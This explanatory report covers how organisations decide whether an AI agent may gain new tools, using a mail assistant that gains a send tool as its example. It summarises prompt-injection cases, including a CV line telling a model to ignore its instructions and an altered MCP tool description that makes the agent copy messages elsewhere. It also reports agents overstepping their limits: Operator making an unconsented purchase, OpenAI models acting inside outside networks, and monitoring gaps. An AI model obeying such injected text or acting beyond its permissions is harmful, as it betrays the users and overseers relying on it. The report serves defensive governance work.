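# Rule-based risk assessment for adding new capabilities to AI systems: how the procedures are structured and where they fail

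## Capabilities, hazards and the parts of a rule-based assessment

A rule-based risk assessment uses fixed questions and decision rules, rather than estimated probabilities, to determine the outcome. Organisations use these assessments to decide whether an AI system may have a new tool, permission or feature. A developer fills in a form about the change, the answers point to a list of possible harms, and a rule converts the result into a yes, a no, or a yes with conditions.

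Risk assessment is needed because language models now read mailboxes, run code and make payments as well as produce text. A small addition to the software around a model can give it such an ability without new training.

### Models, tools and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. A large language model is one trained on a great deal of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. On its own it does nothing else. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how the model suggests opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email, and the user carries out the steps one by one.

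A tool is a software function that a model can call to read from or act on the world outside it. The model writes a structured request, the surrounding software executes it, and the result returns to the model as further input. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps, often with little human oversight. What an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, separates sensor-style tools from tools that act, and notes that an agent with only sensor-style tools has limited direct impact. By contrast, general-purpose tools, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run any code, allow a range of actions that nobody can list in advance.

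The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the common standard for connecting agents to outside servers that offer tools. Calls are short, as in the sample from a release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which contains little more than a tool's name, "search", and an argument, "otters". The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and the protocol prescribes no particular form of user interaction. Whoever builds the application decides whether anybody looks at a call before it runs.

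Agents that read outside text are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which something in that text makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may comply, because it receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's text as one sequence, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process marks some of the text as commands and the rest as data. Programmers can prevent a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. David C thinks there may never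 be an equivalent remedy for language models. He also points out that when a model has tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### The running example

An organisation might run a mail assistant for its staff. The assistant is an agent with access to one employee's mailbox. It reads new messages, searches older ones for context, and writes a summary. Its only tools search the mailbox and open messages, so the employee has to write and send any reply the summary recommends.

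The developers now want to add a tool that sends a message, with the recipient, subject and body as its arguments. The assistant would use it to answer routine mail and follow up on unanswered requests. It would write in the employee's name to addresses inside and outside the organisation, without showing the employee each draft first. The model and the reading tools would stay the same.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide built around a rule against combining certain capabilities, opens with a hypothetical "Email-Bot" that reads an inbox and sends replies. In Gmail, letting a bot that already reads mail also send it would take one extra permission. Google lists "Send email on your behalf" as a separate scope (a unit of access that an application can request) and classes it as "sensitive". Read-only access to mail is another scope, which Google's *Restricted Scopes* classes as "restricted".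 Each label applies to a single scope, but an application with both scopes can read a private message and pass it on, which neither scope allows alone.

### Skill, surroundings and capability

Model skill is how well a model does a task when it has the chance. The model behind the assistant, for example, could write a passable reply before it had a send tool. Researchers often call this skill a "capability", which causes a good deal of confusion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how AI systems might escape human control, similarly uses the word for what a system can do under ideal conditions.

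The same work divides a system's surroundings into affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions, the authorisations to use them. A system can have either without the other. For example, an agent may have technical access to a social media site and be able to read posts there but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no access to the site.

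For assessing a new tool, a capability is what a system can do given both its skill and its surroundings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines capabilities as the actions a system can execute autonomously with the tools and resources it has. The paper introduces the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, a procedure from Singapore's government technology agency that starts with capabilities and uses them to identify hazards and controls. It treats the system's components and design as affordances, and running code or changing permissions as capabilities. The distinction between skill and capability is not perfectly clean, because the paper's list of capabilities also includes planning and fluent conversation, which are closer to skill. But it holds up well for actions that affect the outside world. For example, a system needs a tool to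 send email no matter how well it writes, and even a mediocre writer with that tool can send a damaging message.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) models an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the agent runs, and P its authority and privileges. The change to the mail assistant adds one item to T and one to P but leaves M and E the same, so a test of the model would show no difference between the old assistant and the new one. According to the paper, security risks arise when P exceeds what the task needs and the excess spreads through tool calls, particularly where untrusted input influences them.

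Telling a model not to do something does not remove its ability to do it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product after its user had asked only for the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions, giving purchases and emails as examples, but the agent was still able to buy things. If the mail assistant had a tool that only saved drafts, it could not send mail however badly it misread its instructions.

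Building an assessment around capabilities has practical advantages. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that anyone can check what a system has access to, whereas researchers have not agreed which model skills could lead to a loss of control, what those skills consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Capabilities such as "can search the internet" and "can change code" are also more stable units than product names. Khoo and colleagues explain that lists of tools are a poor substitute because several competing products offer the same web search, and a single MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code.

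### Hazards, risk and controls

A hazard is a way a system could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. One hazard of the new mail assistant is that it could send confidential material to someone outside the organisation. This could happen without an attacker, for example if the model selects the wrong one of two people called Martin.

Likelihood is how probable it is that the harm occurs, over some period or number of uses, and impact is how bad it would be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, define risk as the combination of the two. Impact depends on the setting as much as on the system. Khoo and colleagues observe that an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy and entirely unacceptable in legal work. A risk register is an organisation's standing list of hazards, each tied to its source and its controls. (Usage varies: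 the entries in such a register commonly go by the name of "risks", even before anyone has estimated a probability.)

A control is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its harm smaller. A filter for injected instructions in incoming mail is meant to make a leak less likely. A daily limit on outgoing messages caps how many bad messages can be sent, but does little to prevent the first one. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Khoo and colleagues expect it to be significant for agents even after several controls, in part because a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology where the remaining risk of prompt injection is unacceptable for a system's security.

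### Fixed rules, expert judgement and numbers

An organisation could assess the mail assistant without a fixed procedure by asking an experienced security engineer to study the system, imagine how someone might abuse it, and write an opinion. The engineer would decide which questions mattered and might well think of something that no form covers. The quality of this case-by-case expert judgement depends on the expert and the time available.

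The organisation could instead attempt a quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often each harm will occur and how large it will be, and states the uncertainty. For example, it might estimate the number of misdirected messages a year and their cost. NIST, the US standards institute, reserves the word "quantitative" for assessments whose numbers keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment. A loss of £20,000 is twice a loss of £10,000 in any context, but a hazard rated 4 out of 5 is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated 2. Such ratings are ordinal scores, which rank hazards without measuring how far apart they are. Many rule-based procedures use ordinal scores, and using numbers in this way does not make them quantitative.

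The main obstacle to using real quantities is a lack of data. In a 2010 handbook on IT risk quoted by InterPARES Trust, Kouns and Minoli called purely quantitative methods impractical as a general policy because reliable figures on incidents were scarce. They suggested quick qualitative assessments for everything and detailed analysis for selected high-risk areas. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms is still limited for most risks.

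Organisations prefer rules to experts mostly because rules are easier to apply at scale. Khoo and colleagues accept in-depth, customised assessments of each agent as an interim measure but call them unsustainable in the long run. A form is faster and should be more consistent, since two teams that give the same answers get the same result. Developers can see which controls a capability will require before they start building. People without safety training can also use a form. Threat modelling, the systematic search for ways to attack or misuse a system, is hard for developers who have never studied security, but most people can understand and check a statement like "this agent can send email".

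These arguments are sensible, but they come from the designers of a rule-based framework, who leave the empirical validation of its risks and controls to future work. The promised consistency is also limited, because fixed rules guarantee only that the same answers produce the same result. Two developers assessing the same assistant may still give different answers, and the result may be wrong.

### The five parts

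Procedures differ in their details and their vocabulary, but most have five parts.

1. The trigger rule says which changes need an assessment at all. It might cover every new tool, or only tools that act on the outside world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends a reassessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes.
2. The inventory of capabilities records what the system will be able to do once the change is in place. For the mail assistant it would include searching and reading the mailbox as well as sending, because the old capabilities are still there.
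3. The hazard list connects each capability to the harms it could cause, usually by way of the organisation's risk register.
4. The decision rule turns the answers into an outcome. Some rules require particular controls, and others set a cut-off on a score. A combination rule forbids an agent to hold certain capabilities together, or demands supervision when it does.
5. Approval is the step at which a person or team accepts the outcome, including the residual risk, and lets the change go ahead. Khoo and colleagues have developers declare capabilities, risks and controls on a simple form, which a central governance team then checks.

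Approving a change is different from approving an action. A manager signs off the send tool once, before it goes live, whereas an employee confirms each outgoing message, many times a day, as a control within the system. Because both are called "approval", someone reading a form that records "human approval: yes" can't tell which one the organisation has.

The parts run in sequence, and each uses only what the previous one passes on. If the trigger rule exempts new functions on servers that the organisation has already connected, the send tool goes live without an inventory, however good the hazard list is. If the developer records "email access" as a single capability, as it was when the assistant could only read, the assessment omits the hazards of sending. The decision rule is then never applied to those hazards, and the approver receives a fully completed form that doesn't mention them.

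## Deciding which changes need an assessment

The trigger rule determines whether anyone fills in the assessment form. If a change wrongly skips assessment, the mistake is hard to find later because there is no form to reread, as there would be if a reviewer had underrated a hazard.

Organisations build trigger rules from a few kinds of test. A list names changes that always need an assessment, such as any new tool. A judgement test uses a word like "significant" or "material" and leaves someone to decide which changes qualify. A calendar test requires a new assessment every few months, and an event test requires one after something goes wrong. Most real rules combine these tests, and the judgement test usually decides most cases. Judgement tests are somewhat circular, because a developer has to roughly assess a change to decide that it is too small to assess, and does so without the checklist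 and often without a second opinion.

### Rules that AI developers set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its procedure for managing the risk of very large harms, covers a launch or an update if the system could plausibly cross one of the framework's capability thresholds. The exception is when OpenAI already has a Safeguards Report that deals with the risks in question. "Capability" here mostly means model skill, and the thresholds are levels of skill in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Safeguards Report describes how a deployment could lead to severe harm, what protects against each route to that harm, and what risk remains.

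OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that meet the test:

- every frontier model (one of its most advanced) that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier, including significant agents for internal use only;
- any significant change in the conditions of an existing deployment, such as releasing the model's weights or adding significant new features, that makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable";
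- incremental updates, or smaller models distilled from larger ones, with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

A footnote narrows the last of these. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below its "High" threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. Testing is the obvious way to find such a reason, so the rule relies heavily on somebody suspecting an increase beforehand. In ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers the model, so the trigger depends on expert judgement as well as a fixed rule.

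For new tools, the example about changed conditions is the most useful. OpenAI might accept the argument that a deployment is safe because the model lacks the output channels and permissions needed to cause the harm. If a report relies on that argument and the model then gains the missing channel, the report no longer applies. A small organisation could easily copy this test. If the approval for the mail assistant reads "low risk, because it cannot send anything", adding the send tool makes that sentence false, and nobody has to debate whether the change is "significant".

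The framework's threshold for severe harm is much harder to copy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An assistant that leaked every contract in a mailbox would fall far below that threshold, though OpenAI has other safety measures for smaller harms.

OpenAI also has a trigger rule for legal purposes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, introduced in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework describes how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but the new framework has a lower threshold of harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

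For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating a model's report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. This test has an advantage over rules that apply only to new deployments because it can require an update even when the developer has changed nothing.

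Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exemption for unchanged capabilities could miss important changes if "capabilities" means only model skill, since a model can gain new tools and users in six months without becoming more skilled. The provision on integrations should cover such changes if someone notices them. The exemption for an upcoming release depends on a plan, and the release may be delayed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back to meet its safety standards.

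Two other features of the governance framework would work well at a smaller scale. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification, so reviewers can write the trigger for the next assessment while they still remember their reasons. It may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk profile has changed, and use the results to decide whether to update a report. A light screening test is better than having developers guess whether a full assessment would find anything.

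Anthropic originally built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on what it calls "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Adding a send tool would not trigger a rule like this, because the rule depends on the model's skill. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and follows a comprehensive rewrite in February. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). A revision in May refined the "off-cycle updates" on the risks of individual models. Regular reports on all deployed models are a useful backstop, because they should pick up changes that seemed too small to justify a report of their own.

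When a procedure requires assessments at fixed intervals, the length of the interval is hard to choose. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension is reasonable, but it also gives unassessed changes more time to accumulate.

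There is a good argument for triggers based on model skill. OpenAI tries to test models with the best available scaffolds (the software around a model, including its tools) and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If testers have already given a model strong tools, a customer who later adds an ordinary one should not uncover much new skill. This argument works fairly well for a skill like finding flaws in software, but it doesn't help with the mail assistant, because its main hazard comes from access to one particular mailbox, which no test of the underlying model includes.

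### Triggers in law

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

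Pre-planning makes sense, because nobody wants a full assessment for every routine update. But it rewards a provider for describing its future changes broadly. The part about intended purpose is harder to get around. An assistant that summarised mail and now answers it has a different purpose, even if the new code is only a few lines long. (Most mail assistants would not be high-risk systems under the Act, so the rule is a model to borrow here rather than a duty.)

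Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before deploying functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The UK's Online Safety Act sets a lower threshold. Before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", a provider must carry out a further assessment of how the change would affect the risks from illegal content. A parallel duty covers risks to children. Because the British wording covers "operation" as well as design, it can extend to changes that add no new functionality, such as changing a setting or removing a check.

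Both duties came up in the case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In January 2026, users were getting Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images on X. On 12 January, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation, partly to examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to examine whether X had produced a risk assessment of Grok's functionalities before deploying them. Neither announcement made findings against X. Much can depend on what triggers an assessment, because X already offered a chatbot and a regulator has to decide whether giving it new image functions was an ordinary update or a change that needed its own assessment first.

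An earlier British case concerned My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat for paying subscribers in February 2023 and opened to all users that April. UK data protection law requires an assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. Snap had made one, but in October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice, provisionally finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap revised the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024, satisfied that the new version complied.

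In the Snapchat case, the rule triggered an assessment as intended, and the problem was with the assessment. The regulator issued its preliminary notice more than five months after the chatbot had reached all users. A legal duty to assess before launch depends on the company applying the test honestly, because regulators usually get involved only later.

### Tools in use before any launch

Most of these rules take effect when a company launches or changes a product, but models can have tools well before that, during training and testing. OpenAI allows for this by selecting a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts and threat models indicate a potential severe risk, though deciding whether they do also requires judgement.

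During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models acted within OpenAI's own network and that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the security incident on 21 July and later brought in outside organisations to assess the models' behaviour.

The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a gap in the company's monitoring, which had not covered every run that used tools, whether in training or in inference (the ordinary running of a model). Although monitoring is a control, deciding which runs to monitor requires the same kind of rule as deciding which changes to assess. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It considered these the highest-risk workloads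 because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

OpenAI ranked kinds of work by expected risk and monitored the top of the ranking, but runs lower down could also have tools. This gap was a weakness in the old scope whether or not it caused the incident. OpenAI's post did not say that it did, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

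The new scope relies much less on ranking. For any model at least as capable as its model Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August, it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities and extended the requirement to all inference of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools and requiring a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

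Software can check whether a run uses tools, which makes tool use a much better trigger than "highest-risk". But OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. An organisation that doesn't have the resources to cover everything will have to rank its systems, but it should at least keep a list of the systems with tools that it has decided to leave out.

OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. The existing thresholds remained in use. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* applied one of them to designate Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

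### Four changes to the mail assistant

The table applies the wording of the rules above to changes an ordinary organisation might make to its mail assistant, although none of these rules binds such an organisation. For comparison, the table starts with the simplest rule an organisation might write for itself, "assess every new tool".

The first column of answers covers the send tool. In the second, the developers at first limit sending to colleagues and later allow outside addresses. The third covers a stronger model with the same tools and permissions. In the fourth, the send tool comes from an outside server, whose operator changes it after the organisation has approved it. The answers follow the plain wording of each test.

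| Test for an assessment | New send tool | Wider permission | Stronger model | Tool altered by outside server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new tool | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: existing reports no longer reasonably applicable | Yes, if they relied on the assistant being unable to send | Yes, if they relied on internal sending only | Yes, if the gain in skill is significant | Unclear, since the organisation has changed nothing |
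| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: basis for accepting the risk materially undermined | Probably | Probably | If the gain is material | Yes, once someone has grounds to believe it |
| EU AI Act: unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | Probably, as the purpose changes | Only if it affects compliance | Not if the provider planned for it | Possibly, if anyone finds out |
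| Digital Services Act: new functionality with a likely critical impact | Probably | Doubtful, as the functionality is old | Doubtful | No, as the organisation deploys nothing |
| Online Safety Act: significant change to design or operation | Yes | Probably | Depends on the effect | Doubtful, as the organisation makes no change |

All of the tests can catch the send tool. The harder cases are the changes that don't look like new features.

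The wider permission might be a single line in a settings file. The tool's name and arguments would stay the same, and so would Google's permission to "send email on your behalf", which covers colleagues and strangers alike. A trigger based on new tools or new Google scopes would therefore miss this change. Yet the change creates the most important hazard in this example, because confidential material can now leave the organisation. The trigger needs to cover both the tool and its limits, including who may receive its output, how often it may run, and whether a person confirms each use.

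The stronger model could raise or lower the risk. It might confuse two people called Martin less often and so send fewer messages to the wrong address. It might also be better at finding a sensitive document in an old thread and attaching it to a reply. An inventory of capabilities would be the same for both versions, since both can search, read and send, so an assessment based on capabilities rather than skill would miss the change. The simplest remedy is to make any change of model trigger an assessment, for which a short set of repeat tests would often be enough. If the supplier can replace the model without changing the product name, the organisation also needs a contract or a technical setting that ensures it is notified.

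Rules about "deploying" a functionality or "making" a change depend on the organisation knowing that it has done something. When an outside server changes a tool it provides, no developer submits a request and no release takes place.

### Small changes that add up

A trigger can work correctly on each change and still miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the developers never propose the send tool but make a series of smaller changes instead. In January they add a tool that saves drafts, which seems harmless because the employee still has to press "send". In March they let drafts to colleagues go out automatically after ten minutes unless the employee cancels them. In May they remove the delay for routine replies. In July they add a partner company's addresses to the list of colleagues, and in September they let the assistant treat anyone who has written to the employee before as a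 routine correspondent.

By September the assistant writes to outsiders in the employee's name without showing anyone the draft, which is nearly what the developers would have asked for with the send tool. The change would have met almost any trigger for an assessment if they had proposed it all at once, but it might never meet one when it is made in five steps, each a modest adjustment to the previous version. This can happen without bad faith, although a slow review process does give developers a reason to prefer small steps.

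A numerical trigger can also miss a series of small changes. A rule might require an assessment when a change raises the daily limit on outgoing messages by more than 50%. Suppose a limit of 100 goes up by 40% four times, to 140, 196, about 274 and about 384. The limit nearly quadruples without triggering an assessment, because no single step exceeds 50%. If the rule compared each new limit with the last one assessed, the second step would trigger an assessment, because 196 is 96% more than 100.

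The choice of baseline is as important as the size of the threshold, because a developer who compares each release only with the previous one can miss a large change made in small steps. OpenAI's rules handle this fairly well. The test in the Preparedness Framework is whether the existing reports still apply, and the six-monthly check covers changes since the last update, so small changes should eventually be counted together. In practice, this requires somebody to keep the last assessed version on file and compare the current system with it.

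A calendar test also helps because it doesn't depend on anyone judging a particular change. For the mail assistant, a review every three months would have fallen in April, after automatic sending began but before any message went outside the organisation. The reviewers would need to start from a fresh inventory of the system, because if they only read the list of approved changes, they would see the same series of reasonable steps that everyone else saw.

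### When an approved tool changes

When an agent connects to a server through the Model Context Protocol, it asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a schema that defines its inputs, and a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. The server can change that description after the organisation has approved it. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server does this after the user has consented. The protocol includes a notification for changes to the tool list, but the server has to send it, and a malicious operator can leave it out.

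*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of servers on the public internet, has the best recent data on how quickly these servers change. Padilla gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories, server directories and internet scanning services, and sent each one an opening message to check whether it used the protocol. He did this four times in July 2026, and on 21 July he confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer answered as valid servers.

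An organisation that approved a random selection of those servers would have found about two-fifths of them unreachable three days later. That figure is not a reliable estimate for the servers that organisations actually approve. Padilla confirmed about 640 different servers over the four scans, compared with an estimated total of more than 21,000 reachable in May. He could not see servers that run locally on a user's machine, which may be the majority. His sample also included temporary previews of websites, automated test systems and developers' laptops, all of which come and go for ordinary reasons. The 41.6% comes from a single three-day interval, and a server briefly offline during the later scan would have counted as gone.

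Some evidence also suggests that the most concerning servers last longer. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, nine (22%) had disappeared by the next scan, about half the overall rate. He suggests that these servers support real work rather than experiments. His conclusion that the turnover indicates deployment "without security review" is less convincing, because an address can stop responding whether or not anyone reviewed the server.

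A changed tool is harder to notice than a missing one. If the mail assistant's send tool disappears, the assistant stops sending mail and somebody complains, but if the tool changes, the assistant keeps using it. Padilla tested for changes by requesting a server's list of tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after using a tool, and checking whether the names or schemas had changed without a notification. He found some form of tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers he tested in depth, but that category also includes malicious instructions present from the start, and he gives no separate count for tools that changed. Checks 30 seconds apart would also miss a server whose tools first changed a month after its approval.

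There is no good estimate of how often approved tools change, but an organisation can detect many changes itself. At approval, it can store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and schema (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does). The software around the agent can recompute the fingerprint at every connection and block the tool if it differs from the stored one. The block triggers an assessment, and the tool stays off until someone has assessed the new version. The fingerprint has to include the description, because a check on names and schemas alone, like the one in Padilla's study, could miss a new sentence in the description instructing the model to copy every message to another address.

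A fingerprint still covers only what the server declares about the tool. The operator could change the tool's code without changing that declaration, so that the send tool quietly forwards a copy of each message. To rule that out, the organisation would have to run a fixed version of the server's code on its own machines and treat each upgrade as a change that needs an assessment.

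## Checklists that lead from a capability to its hazards and controls

Once a change triggers an assessment, someone has to work out what could go wrong. With a checklist, experts do much of that work in advance. They list the hazards of each kind of capability and the controls for each hazard, so a developer who knows a system's capabilities can look up the corresponding hazards and controls.

The ARC framework is a useful example because every step is public, from the list of capabilities to the numbered controls. The Responsible AI team at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released it in July 2025 after working with the country's digital ministry and cybersecurity agency, according to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's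 governance framework for agentic AI*.

### Finding the hazards

Under GovTech Singapore's framework, a developer first describes the system's components, design and capabilities. Components are each agent's language model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how agents work together, what each of them may access, and how the organisation monitors them. Every agentic system has components and a design, so GovTech treats the hazards attached to them as a baseline for all systems.

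Khoo and colleagues list 13 capabilities that a system may have. Three are cognitive: planning, delegating to other agents, and choosing tools. Seven concern interaction with people or other systems, and range from conversation and web search to business transactions and "official communication". The remaining three are running code, managing files and data, and managing computer systems. A capability belongs to the system as a whole, so if one agent in a group of six can search the web, the developer ticks web search for the group.

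The developer then looks up each component, design element and capability in the risk register. Each entry in the register combines a source, a way of failing and a type of harm. An agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction. For example, an agent that manages data may send so many inefficient queries that it overwhelms the database. (Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" only for the type of harm.)

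Twenty sources, three ways of failing and nine types of harm give 540 combinations, many of which make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only those that academic research or industry cases support. Their draft register has 46 entries, made up of 18 baseline hazards and 28 that belong to particular capabilities.

### Choosing the controls

Most systems will have too many hazards on this list to manage comfortably, so the next step is to drop the less important ones. The developer rates the impact and likelihood of each hazard from 1 to 5. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* offers wording for each level. For instance, an impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 or minor, reversible harm to people, and a likelihood of 4 means the failure is likely and people have observed it in comparable systems. The organisation sets a minimum for both ratings, and hazards below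 this "relevance threshold" need no further action.

For each hazard that remains, the developer turns to the register's list of controls, which come in three levels:

- Level 0, or "cardinal", controls are fundamental requirements that a team must adopt as they stand.
- Level 1, or "standard", controls are ones that a team should adopt or meaningfully adapt.
- Level 2, or "best practice", controls are recommendations for high-risk systems.

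An agent that searches the web, for example, may read a malicious page that contains a prompt injection. The listed controls include a filter that detects such attacks, a filter that cleans web content before it enters the prompt, and a search service that returns structured results so the agent doesn't have to read raw pages.

Organisations have some room to adapt these controls. One Level 1 control requires human approval before "high-impact actions", a vague term. GovTech Singapore suggests that a large company might require a manager to approve any transaction above $1,000 or any change to more than 100 records. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* describes the approach as "comply-or-explain", so a team may depart from a recommended control if it can justify this.

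Finally, the team judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. GovTech provides no template for this step because the answer depends heavily on the use case, but it gives an example from its own developers, who had built a system of six agents that checks factual claims against the web and an internal knowledge base. Of the 35 hazards assessed, six scored above the threshold, and the team chose controls for each. It then identified three remaining problems: sophisticated prompt injections that get past the filters, early errors that spread through later steps, and unreliable sources that the system treats as reliable. The team chose to monitor the system for unusual activity, collect user feedback, and begin with small pilots that subject experts would check.

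### The Researcher and Vibe Coder examples

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the method on two hypothetical systems. One of them, Researcher, clarifies a user's question, plans the research, searches the web and writes a report. Its three capabilities are planning, natural language communication and web search. According to the paper, 38 hazards apply to it. With a threshold of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten hazards remain, with 17 associated controls.

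The ratings come with short reasons. Prompt injection from websites gets 4 for impact, because the damage could extend beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it and need no special access. Revealing personal information gets only 2 for impact, because anything Researcher finds is already on the public web. That hazard would deserve a much higher rating in an agent that reads private mail.

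Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who can't program, and deploys them to a staging environment where users can test them before any public release. It has seven capabilities, including running code and managing systems. Of the 48 hazards that apply to it, 25 remain. One of these is the deletion of files or database tables. It scores 3 for impact because the app never reaches production, and 4 for likelihood because a similar tool from the company Replit had already failed in this way.

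The assessment of Vibe Coder keeps 25 hazards, two and a half times as many as Researcher's, but it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the system itself. As the authors point out, the hypothetical company behind Vibe Coder has a lower threshold, 3 for both ratings. Some of the 25 hazards would have been dropped under Researcher's threshold.

The totals also don't match the register in the paper's appendix. The register has 46 entries, so the total of 48 for Vibe Coder can't be right. Repeating the lookup gives 28 hazards for Researcher and 37 for Vibe Coder, if the hazards of generated content count for both, as they do in the paper's ratings. The text keeps ten hazards for Researcher, but two of them are numbered 53 and 54, which don't exist in the register. The detailed ratings cover 27 hazards and keep nine. The totals most likely come from an earlier register with about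 ten more baseline entries. Khoo and colleagues repeat the totals in the version for a 2026 conference.

The discrepancy barely weakens the paper's argument, but an organisation could easily make the same mistake. A form completed against last year's register looks just like one completed against the current register, unless it records which version the developer used.

### The mail assistant before and after it can send

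The read-only mail assistant starts with the 18 baseline hazards. Its developers would probably tick natural language communication because the assistant writes summaries (six more entries), tool use because it chooses between searching and opening messages (one more), and file and data management because it queries a store of messages (four more). The total would be 29.

Many of the 29 entries are easy to dismiss. The assistant is a single agent, so errors can't spread between agents, and its tools are read-only, so it can't delete anything. The entries on exposing sensitive data and on prompt injection through files deserve more thought, but the assistant shows its summary only to the employee, who can already read the whole mailbox. An injected instruction might make the summary misleading, which would usually be a nuisance but occasionally more serious.

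The developers now add the send tool. GovTech Singapore places autonomous emailing under official communication, for which the register lists two hazards, misrepresentation of authorship and inaccurate promises or statements. Both apply here. The assistant writes in the employee's name, so recipients may assume that the employee wrote the message, and it could promise a customer a refund that nobody has authorised. A careful developer might also tick business transactions, since an email can accept an offer. That would add the hazards of unauthorised transactions and leaked transaction credentials.

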